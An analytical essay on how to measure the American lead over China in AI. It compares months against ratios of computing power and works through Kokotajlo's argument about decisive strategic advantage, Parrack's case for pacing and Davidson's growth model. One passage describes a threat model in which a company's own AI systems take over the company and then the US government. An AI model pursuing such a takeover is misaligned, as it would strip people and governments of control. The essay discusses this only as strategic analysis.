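Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the next day Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Its main evidence was Arena, a site that ranks models by which answers people prefer. Kimi K3 ranked above the newest American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at building the visible parts of websites. In the general text ranking, it beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. Chow (2026), writing in the *South China Morning Post*, said in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks for the first time. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, the analyst Ryan Fedasiuk titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI".

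A week after the announcement, the American and British government evaluators published very different results for the same model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared how well Kimi K3 and the best American models could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The American models gained the ability to run any code they chose in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29.

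The contrast continued through the autumn. In September, Chan and Castillo (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S*, that China was rapidly catching up, and *China Daily* later published its 3 percent figure. In November, Wang described an American lead of six to nine months, and Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

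Different measures explain only part of the disagreement. *China Daily* used a percentage, and the growing gap that Wang described was in computing power. But most of the disagreement was between people who all measured the lead in time, using different tests at different points in the release cycle. The July reports came within days of a major Chinese release, whereas by November Anthropic had released Fable 5.1. Ahmed's nine months was also a possible future lag, not a current one.

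scaling01's analysis isolates the effect of the tests, because it applies one method to both indexes. On the Artificial Analysis index, the trend lines of the two countries cross in late 2027. On Epoch AI's, they never cross. The ceiling of 100 on the Artificial Analysis index could be part of the reason, but when scaling01 stretched the upper end of the scale to correct for it, the two fastest Chinese laboratories still had higher peak rates of improvement than the American ones.

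Some headlines also present the size of a lag as a trend. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported CAISI's eight-month estimate in May. An eight-month lead could be growing or shrinking, and CAISI's next assessment implied six months. UK AISI's cyber estimates also fell, from between six and ten months for earlier open models to between four and seven.

### Converting months into computing power

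A lead in months and a lead in chips can be put on one scale with an estimate of how fast algorithms improve. If algorithms become $a$ times as efficient each year, a follower whose algorithms are $\tau$ years old needs $R$ times the leader's computing power to get the same result, where

$$R = a^{\tau}, \qquad \tau = \frac{\ln R}{\ln a}.$$

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that $a$ is about 6. A six-month lead is then equivalent to having $6^{0.5}$, or about 2.4, times the computing power, and a nine-month lead is equivalent to having 3.8 times. Conversely, a ninefold advantage in computing power is equivalent to a lead of 1.23 years, or about 15 months, and a sevenfold advantage is equivalent to a lead of 13 months.

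By this conversion, the American lead in chips is about twice as long as the lead in models. The difference may arise because Chinese laboratories use their chips more efficiently or learn from American models, or because American companies use many of their chips for something other than training their best models.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 less than six months later. Epoch AI estimates that training took $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations for GPT-5 and $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ for Kimi K2.5, about one-eleventh as many. Six months of algorithmic progress at the sixfold annual rate would account for only a 2.4-fold reduction.

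The estimate for GPT-5 may be too high, and Epoch AI labels it speculative. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. If public estimates are also too high for other American companies' models, comparisons that use them exaggerate how much more computing power the American models needed.

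The rate for converting an advantage into time is also uncertain. Patel and Han's experiments showed about a 44-fold gain over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a ninefold advantage would equal a lead of about three and a half years instead of 15 months. Their training runs were tiny and covered only pretraining, so the sixfold rate is probably closer for frontier models, but nobody has a precise figure. The rate also differs between the two countries if some techniques work better in larger training runs, as in Davidson's example.

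The formula also assumes that the leader's training runs stay the same size. If they triple in size each year while algorithms improve sixfold, effective compute grows 18-fold a year, and a ninefold advantage is a lead of only nine months. Kaplan's account partly supports leaving this growth out, since it attributes most of the recent gains in capability to algorithms.

Kaplan nevertheless called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Laboratories use chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so a country with nine times the chips may find improvements faster. The conversion leaves this out because it assumes that algorithmic progress depends only on time. Fifteen months is best read as the time algorithmic progress alone would take to make up for the missing chips, not as a forecast of when China will catch up.

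### Unreleased models and copied abilities

Public scores and release dates don't show the capabilities of unreleased models. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, although it may have differed from the one that partners received in April. The public got a model of similar strength, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, three and a half months after staff had access. That delay is slightly longer than the lag that Raschka measured in December.

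Epoch AI therefore warns that its method may understate the distance between open and closed models. CAISI can correct for some of this because it tested Mythos Preview. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, and if both sides held their models back for equally long, the lag between public models would roughly match the true gap. scaling01 suspects that American laboratories wait longer, partly because they do more safety testing, and guesses that the true gap could therefore be a month longer than the public one. National totals of computing power don't depend on release dates, but they don't measure what the chips have produced.

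Scores also can't show how a follower acquired an ability. Axios reported that Anthropic had accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of training their systems on millions of exchanges with American models. The Decoder reported that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and it regarded the weak cyber results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 as support for the allegation. A simpler possible explanation is that Moonshot put its effort elsewhere, since none of the 35 benchmark scores it published for the model was for cybersecurity.

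scaling01 looked for the effect of distillation in the data and found that Chinese laboratories had been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since some time between August and October 2025. Distillation could produce that pattern, but so could tuning to well-known tests, the relative ease of following a path that others have found, or luck. The American crackdown on distillation may help to separate these explanations. If copying accounts for much of the recent progress, the Chinese lag should grow once access to American models becomes harder, even if the American laboratories don't speed up.

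## The case for measuring a lead in time

Late-2026 estimates put the American lead at three to nine months, which would have decided few past arms races. The best-known argument that so short a lead could still be decisive comes from a 2019 post by Kokotajlo, who later withdrew a central step because he had confused two ways of measuring a lead.

### Thirty industrial years

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had described the future as "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Many people inferred that no single project could gain a decisive advantage in such a gradual takeoff, since progress would be continuous, rivals would always be close behind and coalitions would form against the frontrunner. In the post, Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's description but disputed the inference.

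Kokotajlo argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. He thought the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 percent chance of beating the entire world of 1910. Most of his evidence concerns weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and newer ships soon made those steamships obsolete too. Aircraft with a 30-year advantage would keep winning dogfights until they ran out of ammunition. Small countries with better technology also regularly beat much larger empires in colonial wars. No great power ever got 30 years ahead of all the others, but he concluded that one that did could have taken over the world.

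The next step applies this to AI. If technology advances $s$ times as fast as it did in the industrial era, 30 years of industrial progress take only $30/s$ years, so the lead needed is

$$T_{\text{needed}} = \frac{30\text{ years}}{s}.$$

By this formula, the lead needed would be three years if progress were 10 times as fast as in the industrial era, and a little under four months if it were 100 times as fast. A lead of nine months would be enough at 40 times the industrial pace, and three months at 120 times, provided that military and industrial power sped up along with research.

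A project would still have to get that far ahead and stay there. Kokotajlo's opponents said a project would need to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. He answered with a simple model in which every project can use all public innovations plus its own secret ones. In this model, the project with the most secret innovations is ahead of every other project, even if it makes only a small share of the world's discoveries.

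How long a leading project stays ahead depends on how fast its secrets leak. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only a little during a takeoff, because they depend on people and institutions that will not become 10 or 100 times as fast. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, and still needed four more years to make its own. Kokotajlo also thought that investors or a government could support a leading project for about five years without forcing it to sell its technology.

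England tried to keep its early industrial technology to itself and failed, because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled blueprints and expertise past customs officials. Kokotajlo thought an AI project could keep its secrets more easily, since it would need to do so for a few years within one organisation rather than for decades across an entire economy. Parrack is less confident that today's laboratories can keep theirs, and calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can copy or steal most of it overnight.

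In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading project starts a year ahead, but leaks and sales cut its lead to six months. He wrote that six months would by then be like 15 to 150 years of the industrial era, which requires progress 30 to 300 times as fast as in that era. He had started with a range of 10 to 100 times, at which six months would be like only 5 to 50 years. At the slow end of that range, a six-month lead would be far too short for a decisive advantage.

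### Objections to the thirty-year figure

A commenter objected that the German army of 1939 could not have functioned in 1910. It relied on foreign trade, including Soviet supplies until 1941, and had too little fuel and ammunition in reserve to finish conquering western Europe. The industry of 1910 could not have produced enough fuel and ammunition of the necessary quality, so the tanks would have run out of fuel. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would have conquered western Europe before its economy collapsed, or would have reorganised its economy within a year or two and then won. When the commenter pressed the point about reserves, Kokotajlo allowed that it might be right.

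The objection weakens the thought experiment more than the claim about leads. A country that pulled 30 years ahead would have built up its own suppliers along the way, and would lose only the foreign ones that turned against it. The same commenter's other example is harder to answer. The United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001 with far more modern weapons than its opponents, whose serious arms mostly dated from a war that ended in 1989, but the invasion still ended in political defeat. Bostrom's definition requires control, and a technological lead large enough to destroy an army may not be enough to control a country.

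Another commenter pointed out that the 30-year figure is based on great powers, which already held a sizeable share of the world's resources. An AI project spending a billion dollars a year has about a hundred-thousandth of world income, so it would have to double almost 17 times to equal world income. Kokotajlo agreed that the lead needed depends on a project's initial size, but he doubted that income was the right measure of size. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with less than a hundred-thousandth of the region's income and ruled it three years later.

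### A lead in ideas and a lead in clock time

In his January 2021 *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo called his original argument wrong. He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in a soft takeoff, and that leads of this length were reasonably common. His mistake was to argue that a leader had a good chance of keeping such a lead for several years. He had confused the number of ideas a leader had hoarded with the time a follower would need to catch up on them.

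Suppose a leader is 90 ideas ahead and the follower finds 30 ideas a year. The leader is then 3 years ahead. If the pace of research rises to 300 ideas a year, the same 90 ideas give a lead of only 0.3 years. The leader would need to be 900 ideas ahead to keep its 3-year lead.

In Kokotajlo's revised model, each project's rate of progress is proportional to the number of ideas it can use. If every project hoards all its ideas, the leader finds new ones faster than the others, so its lead in ideas grows while its lead in time stays the same. He compared this to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them increases as they accelerate, but the second car is always three seconds behind.

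He then considered a leader that finds 10 percent of its new ideas itself and gets the rest from public research. In the analogy, 90 percent of the first car's acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally. The distance between the cars still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

A short calculation shows by how much. Let $A$ be the number of ideas the leader can use, $G$ its lead in ideas, and $q$ the share of its new ideas that it finds itself and keeps secret. Assume that the follower also keeps its own discoveries secret, and that each project's own research yields $k$ new ideas a year for every idea it can use. The public ideas reach both sides and do not affect $G$, so

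$$\frac{dG}{dt} = kG, \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{k}{q}A.$$

The lead in ideas therefore grows in proportion to $A^{q}$. Dividing it by the pace of research gives the approximate lead in time, which is proportional to $A^{q-1}$. With $q = 0.1$, a tenfold increase in pace multiplies the lead in ideas by 1.26 and cuts the lead in time to about an eighth. A leader that was 90 ideas and 3 years ahead would then be 113 ideas and 4.5 months ahead.

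Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a 3-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead would have been in the twentieth century. Some forces favour the leader, which attracts talent and investment, can lobby for regulations that hold back its competitors, and may get more data from its users. He thought these forces would have to be very strong to make up for the automatic loss.

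### When the lead required shrinks too

Kokotajlo kept his conjecture that the lead required becomes shorter as progress speeds up, and this undoes much of the retraction. If research produced $r_0$ ideas a year in the industrial era and produces $r$ a year now, the leader's actual lead in time is $G/r$ and the lead it needs is $30r_0/r$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{G/r}{30\,r_0/r} = \frac{G}{30\,r_0},$$

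and the present pace cancels out. If the industrial pace was 30 ideas a year, a decisive lead was 900 ideas then and is still 900 ideas at 300 a year. The leader with 90 ideas has a tenth of what it needs at either pace. Its lead has fallen from 3 years to 0.3, but the lead required has fallen from 30 years to 3. On these assumptions, the lead in ideas decides.

The next table starts with a leader that is 90 ideas and 3 years ahead and shows its position after the pace rises tenfold.

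| Share of its new ideas that the leader finds and hoards | Lead in ideas | Lead in time | Share of the 900 ideas required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 90 | 0.3 years | 10% |
| 10% | 113 | 0.38 years | 13% |
| 30% | 180 | 0.6 years | 20% |
| 100% | 900 | 3 years | 100% |

The 2019 argument depended on the situation in the last row. In the two middle rows, the leader's advantage in time has shrunk sharply, yet the leader is somewhat closer to a decisive lead than when it started. Kokotajlo guessed in his review that a single company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff would probably gain a decisive advantage. By this calculation, a company that started only 3 years ahead would not, because even after a hundredfold increase in pace it would have about 40 percent of the ideas required. His guess could still be right if the company started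 further ahead or needed fewer than 900 ideas.

One commenter on the review asked whether the ability to gain a decisive advantage might be linked to a lead in ideas rather than in clock time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". He had assumed that the ability comes from a lead in time, then added that the lead needed shrinks as progress accelerates. He suspected that a better model would start from ideas, and he hoped to confirm this with data showing that the years needed had fallen in step with the rise in ideas produced per year.

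The cancellation also depends on what "ten times faster" means. In Kokotajlo's model, research produces ten times as many ideas a year because the stock of ideas is ten times as large, but the stock still takes as long to double. If a decisive advantage requires a certain ratio of ideas rather than a certain number, the required lead in years does not shrink, and the retraction stands in full. Christiano's phrase suggests instead that the doubling time becomes 10 to 100 times shorter. Then 3 years contain as many doublings as 30 years used to, and the required lead shrinks even if the advantage depends on the ratio. So the figure of 0.3 to 3 years is compatible with either view of what makes a lead decisive.

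Slow leaks could also protect the lead in time. Another commenter suggested that spying and leaking are largely social processes, which may not speed up as much as research does. If a secret takes a year to reach the follower, for example, the follower stays a year behind on secrets, however many the leader finds in that year. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but was unsure whether it would outweigh the lead's automatic shrinkage. He would predict only that a decisive advantage is "probably" more likely this time than in the past.

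### Countries and companies

Christiano accepted more of the argument than Kokotajlo had expected. In a reply that the review quotes, he agreed that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually "win a war handily", and that this would tend to happen over shorter and shorter periods if progress accelerated. He did not think the same applied to companies. He argued that a project with more computing power than all others combined would already account for a large share of the world's spending, and would be better described as a coalition of states.

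A company that hoards its technology instead of selling it earns less than its competitors and has less to invest in the next round of research. Kokotajlo answered that a government could tax a fast-growing economy and spend the money on a secret project, which would have all the public ideas as well as its own. A country can also restrict exports for all its companies at once, so it may be able to hoard a much larger share of the ideas it uses than any one company can.

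Kokotajlo still thinks companies are dangerous, because small groups have often gained control of large ones. He imagines a company taking over the American government rather than fighting it, through lobbying and activism with the help of advanced technology, usually after its own AI systems have taken over the company. Comparing the fleets of 1850 and 1860 does little to show how large a lead such a takeover would require.

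### Months a leader can spend

Time is also a useful measure for a leader that cannot dominate anyone. Such a leader can pause for almost all of its forward lead before its rival catches up, and use that time for safety work or negotiation.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described this use of a lead in an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, it could perhaps spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, it would have to worry both that Chinese systems were unsafe and that China would use them to dominate the United States. A country can widen its lead by accelerating or by holding its adversary back. Accelerating leaves less time to be careful, so Amodei favoured holding China back with export controls on chips.

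Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if they close the loopholes in chip controls and stop Chinese laboratories from distilling American models. In its favourable scenario, China does not match the new American capabilities of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules. In the unfavourable one, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic expects such a close race to push companies into releasing models without prudent safety measures, and to make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind.

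Anthropic states its goal as a lead in time, although it describes computing power in ratios. It cites estimates that Huawei's output of computing power will halve relative to Nvidia's between 2026 and 2027, and that tighter controls would give America about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. But writing rules and testing models take calendar time, and a government cannot tell from a ratio of 11 how long it has. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that algorithms improve sixfold each year. At that rate, an 11-fold advantage in computing power is equivalent to about 16 months, which is within Anthropic's range.

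Computer security is the clearest example of why the length of a lead matters. With access to Claude Mythos Preview, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025. Such a model is most useful to defenders before attackers have one as good, so its value depends on how long that period lasts. The same is true of a military advantage. Anthropic expects governments to field new AI capabilities "in weeks, not years", so a lead of many months would leave plenty of time to use them. It also expects a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line, with each new capability giving the leader another period of exclusive use.

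Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories that these policies would restrict. The political scientist Jeff Ding disputes much of its case in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He thinks Anthropic attaches too much importance to the next two years, because he expects AI to spread through economies and armies over a much longer period. He is not convinced that a large American lead would make AI safer, and cites a theoretical paper by Armstrong and colleagues on AI races. In that paper, when teams keep their progress private, adding teams increases the danger at low levels of capability but reduces it at high ones. Ding also thinks tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation with China. If so, the policy that gives America more months to negotiate would also make negotiation harder.

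### How much time would be enough

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks strategies by the time each would leave for safety work. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and allows about 10 years. In Plan B, the American government secures a lead of 1 to 3 years. Plan C has only a leading company's lead of 2 to 9 months. Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months would be enough for Plan B, but the American lead in late 2026 is about as long as Plan C's.

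The value of a month also changes over time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the weak models of that time could teach researchers little about dangerous ones, whereas current models are much more informative. He now believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure, if developers used it to advance alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposed a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

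Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, thinks a year or two is too little. Writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, and that an agreement with China is probably necessary because the American lead is "nowhere near that long". The group's proposal, which Rodriguez and Cox summarise, is a verified deal between the two countries that delays superintelligence until 2040. On this view, the best use of a short lead is to negotiate a delay longer than the lead.

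A leader can also use up its time without gaining much. Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland gives the group's highly uncertain median projections for this proposal and two smaller measures.

| Measure | Projected delay |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days for each new model | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all white-collar work |
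| Waiting period of 14 days throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks for the same two milestones |
| Postponing one pretraining run by 6 weeks while other research continues | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |

The 14-day period, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, is therefore worth far more than the six-week postponement. The length of a pause is a poor measure of the time it gains, because research that continues elsewhere in the company can make up for most of the delay.

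Kokotajlo's correction matters more for this use of a lead than for the question of domination. When research speeds up tenfold, a leader with 90 hoarded ideas is ahead by 3.6 months instead of 3 years. If AI also makes safety research ten times as fast, the same technical work may fit in the shorter period, though Lifland doubts that even AI-assisted research could solve alignment with high confidence in a year or two. Treaties and laws depend on diplomats and legislatures, and nothing in Kokotajlo's model makes them faster. In the case where 90 percent of new ideas are public, the leader's advantage grows from 90 ideas to 113, but its time for negotiating falls from three years to four and a half months.

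## The case for measuring a lead as a ratio

The basic reason for measuring a lead as a ratio is that in a direct contest, each side uses what it has at the time, and its prospects depend on what the other side has. A country with 60 units of a weapon against a rival's 10 has the same absolute lead as a country with 1,050 against a rival's 1,000, but the first outnumbers its rival six to one while the second is close to parity. The lead can also be expressed as a share of the total, so 9 to 1 is a share of 90 percent. A leader that wants time for treaties or safety work has to measure its lead in months instead.

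People who make this case about AI usually apply it to computing power, because a rival can copy an idea but has to make, buy or smuggle a chip. According to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, algorithmic secrets leak too easily for either the United States or China to get far ahead on algorithms, and finding better algorithms also takes chips. In Senate testimony for the Hudson Institute in June 2026, David Feith acknowledged China's strengths in engineers and energy but said "the decisive factor is likely to be compute".

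### Faster research from more chips

Parrack's argument for pacing is the most developed version of this case. Parrack calls the ninefold American advantage in computing power a multiyear lead. Nine is a little over three doublings, so if Chinese computing power doubled every year, China would need just over three years to reach the current American level.

Part of the advantage turns into research speed, since a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments at once and employ more AI researchers. The gain is less than proportional, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable AI. If speed rises as a fixed power of computing power, the exponent is

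$$\frac{\ln 1.9}{\ln 3.5} \approx 0.51,$$

which is very nearly a square root. Doubling the chips makes research about 43 percent faster, and doubling the speed takes almost four times the chips.

A steady advantage in speed produces a growing lead in time. Suppose the United States gave up its whole research lead to work on safety, then resumed at 1.9 times China's pace. Each month it would make as much progress as China makes in 1.9 months, so after less than seven months China would need six months to reach the American level. If the lead is measured backward, by how long ago the United States was at China's current level, a six-month lead would take almost 13 months to build. Parrack suggests that the United States could instead match China's research speed with a fraction of its own chips, or use twice as much computing power for research as China and slowly pull further ahead.

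The record so far gives only weak support for the 1.9 figure. Without copying, a laboratory that did research 1.9 times as fast as its rival would add almost six months a year to its backward lead. Epoch AI's measurements of the lag for open models, three months and then four, show much slower growth. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a more extreme example. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Yet GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (now called Z.ai) released the following June, was only about six months behind.

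Copying could explain how followers keep up, and Parrack wants pacing partly as a chance to secure American laboratories against spies. Chips also may not speed up research this much yet. Parrack expects them to speed it up more as AI does more of the research itself, so the figure may describe the next few years better than the last few. CNAS (2025) similarly expected the country with the most computing power to enter a self-reinforcing cycle in which the gap between American and Chinese capabilities widens. In Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang describes one part of such a cycle, in which American laboratories earn more and their salaries and chips attract researchers from China.

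Parrack also doubts that running at full speed always produces the fastest progress. By October 2026, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had set OpenAI back weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of those delays.

### Nine times as many AI workers

Chips also run finished models. Astral Codex Ten divides the AI race into computing power, models and applications. Parrack argues that a lead in computing power would give the United States a lead in applications even if Chinese models were just as good, because it could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. Parrack thinks this would be enough to put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker and still outnumber China everywhere else.

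Parrack considers the nine-to-one US lead in computing power something of a minimum. If China has one unit of computing power and puts half of it into research, and the United States has nine units and matches that amount, China has 0.5 units left for deployment and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much.

The absolute gap in deployment is eight units in both cases (9 minus 1, or 8.5 minus 0.5). The ratio rises from 9 to 17 only because China has halved its deployment, which it would presumably do only if it expected to gain more from the research. The ratio stays at or above 9 only if the United States spends no larger a share of its chips on research than China does. If the United States spent half its chips on research and China a fifth, the ratio of AI workers would be 5.6.

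The next table extends Parrack's example. It treats each country's research as one project, uses the exponent of 0.51 throughout, and assumes that China always spends half its chips on research.

| American research computing power, as a multiple of China's | American research speed, as a multiple of China's | American deployment, as a multiple of China's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 17 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 16 |
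| 3.5 | 1.9 | 14.5 |
| 9 | 3.1 | 9 |

If the United States went from matching China's research to doing twice as much, it would reduce its deployment by only a seventeenth. On these assumptions pacing is feasible, since a country with nine times the chips can stay ahead in research and keep most of its chips for other work.

Lennart Heim had made the argument about deployment a year and a half earlier, in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). Heim compared chips to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make as many kinds of product, or sell them as cheaply, as a competitor with ten factories. Similarly, China could train a model as good as the best American one but be unable to run it for nearly as many users. Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025, which was too early, since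 most estimates from 2026 still show a lag of several months. But the United States would have more AI workers whether or not Chinese models caught up.

Estimates of the ratio vary widely. Heim wrote of roughly ten times China's computing power, while a chart in the commentary gives the United States 77 percent of a total and China 12, a ratio of 6.4. CSIS counted chips and projected 14.3 million AI accelerators for the United States and 4.6 million for China by the end of 2025, a ratio of only about three to one. American chips are better on average. By Heim's estimate, matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C. Much of China's stock is also Nvidia hardware, so that rate doesn't apply to every chip. If it did, a lead of three to one in chips would be about nine to one in computing power. Similar facts can therefore be described as a threefold or a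 ninefold lead, depending on whether one counts chips or measures computing power.

### Shares of world output

In a 2025 paper for Forethought on whether one country could outgrow the rest, Davidson applied the same reasoning to whole economies. Equal exponential growth keeps each country's share of world output constant, but AI could end this if it automated both mental and physical work. A country could then use its output to create more labour, which would produce more output, and its growth would keep accelerating. In Davidson's hyperbolic model, an economy twice the size grows at twice the percentage rate, so the largest pulls away. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

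Trade makes it much harder for a single country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If the countries that produce the other 75 percent trade with one another, each can use what the others make, and they grow like a single economy three times the size of the American one. In the model, they then grow three times as fast as the United States, and the American share shrinks. When the world consists of two blocs, the larger one grows faster, so a country needs more than 50 percent of world output to outgrow everyone else.

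Davidson thinks AI could lift the United States above that level. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent of world output. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, from a third to eight thirds, the American share would be 73 percent, close to Davidson's figure. The share itself could not rise eightfold, because it starts at 25 percent. A group of countries could get there sooner, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also has a coalition in mind, and wants democracies to "collectively dominate the AI value chain".

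But no country makes everything it needs. American chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and a sudden end to trade would force each side to reinvent what it used to buy. Davidson answers that equal losses would not change each country's share of the total. If every country's output fell to a third of its current level, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. The losses might not be equal, though, because a country on its own would probably lose more than a large bloc whose members kept trading with one another.

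A coalition could also break up for the same reason it formed. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25, and anyone who foresees this may refuse to join. Davidson expects a shared ideology to hold some coalitions together. A national government doesn't have this problem, because it can stop half its economy from splitting off.

Davidson finds diffusion a more convincing objection. AI is most valuable when it directs workers and machines, and most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. An American AI system might teach workers in a German factory to build better robots, but the robots and the factory would both be in Germany. American companies would compete to sell such services, and to prevent this Washington would have to ban sales that made the United States richer. Davidson's conclusion therefore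 depends on a concerted effort to stop diffusion, and Davidson is unsure whether any country would make one.

A large share could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space. Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy, so almost all of that energy is still unclaimed. Once technology stopped improving, followers would catch up, and a leader with 90 percent of world output would lose its advantage unless it had already taken 90 percent of the solar system's energy.

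Davidson's example of a single company shows how a ratio argument can still depend on time. A company that monopolised the best AI might own a trillion dollars of physical capital, while the rest of the world owned about 400 trillion. To overtake the rest of the world in nine months, the company would have to double its capital almost nine times, or about once a month. Davidson at first expected capital to double about once a year after the arrival of human-level AI, which would multiply the company's holdings by only 1.7 in nine months. Davidson now finds much faster growth more plausible, because the AI available after a burst of self-improvement would be far more capable.

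### Whether a leader can use and keep its total

Parrack considers three objections to relying on computing power: China might pool its chips while the United States could not, export controls might fail during a slowdown, and the United States might accidentally lose its lead.

America's advantage in research would shrink more than its other advantages if China pooled its computing power and American laboratories did not. Suppose five American laboratories divide the country's nine units of computing power equally and share no results, while China puts its one unit into a single project. Each American laboratory has 1.8 times as much computing power as the Chinese project and, at Parrack's rate, does research about 1.35 times as fast. A single American project with all nine units would be about three times as fast as the Chinese one. If nine American laboratories divided the total equally,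 none of them would have an advantage over China.

CSIS takes this objection furthest, as it considers concentrated computing power more important than national totals. It cites China's National Unified Computing Power Network, a project launched in 2022 to pool computing power across the country. The network was to reach 300 exaflops by 2025, far less than the roughly 8,840 exaflops that CSIS projected for the five main American laboratories at the end of 2024. However, CSIS suspects that China may have chosen a modest target to avoid alarming the United States.

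But China can't use the same chips for research and deployment at once. If it put them all into one research project, it would have none left to run AI workers, and the ninefold American advantage in deployment would become unlimited. Dividing chips among companies also matters less for deployment than for research, because thousands of companies can run AI workers without coordinating. It would matter in a war, because a government that wanted nine defenders for every attacker would first have to take chips from the companies and customers using them.

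Smuggling has already reduced the ratio. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of smuggled computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2025, roughly a third of China's total. If an estimate of a ninefold lead leaves out the smuggled chips, the true ratio is about six, or about four at the top of Epoch AI's range (1.6 million). *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. Washington has been tightening the rules, and a new Commerce Department regulation restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips over the internet (Kurland, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, 2026).

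Even a large failure would leave the United States ahead for some time. If American computing power stopped growing, China's would still have to grow 4.5-fold to reach half the American total. Pacing, as Parrack defines it, limits how many chips the laboratories use for research, so the country can keep buying chips at the same rate.

### Numbers against quality

An accidental loss of the lead would be a harder test, because the United States would then have more AI workers than China but worse ones. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes an option in which the government could require companies to spend all their computing power on running existing models during a temporary pause. If China kept spending half of its chips on research, the United States would have 18 times as much deployment as China, but Chinese models would keep improving and might overtake the American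 ones.

Parrack discounts the advantage in research because research is hard to divide among many workers, but doesn't discount the ninefold advantage in AI workers. That is reasonable for millions of separate jobs, such as answering customers or checking different pieces of software. If the work is as hard to divide as research, nine times as many workers achieve only about three times as much. Combat may be different, because Lanchester's laws, two classic models of battle, imply that a side with nine times the numbers can match an opponent each of whose fighters is 9 or 81 times as good, depending on how the two sides fight.

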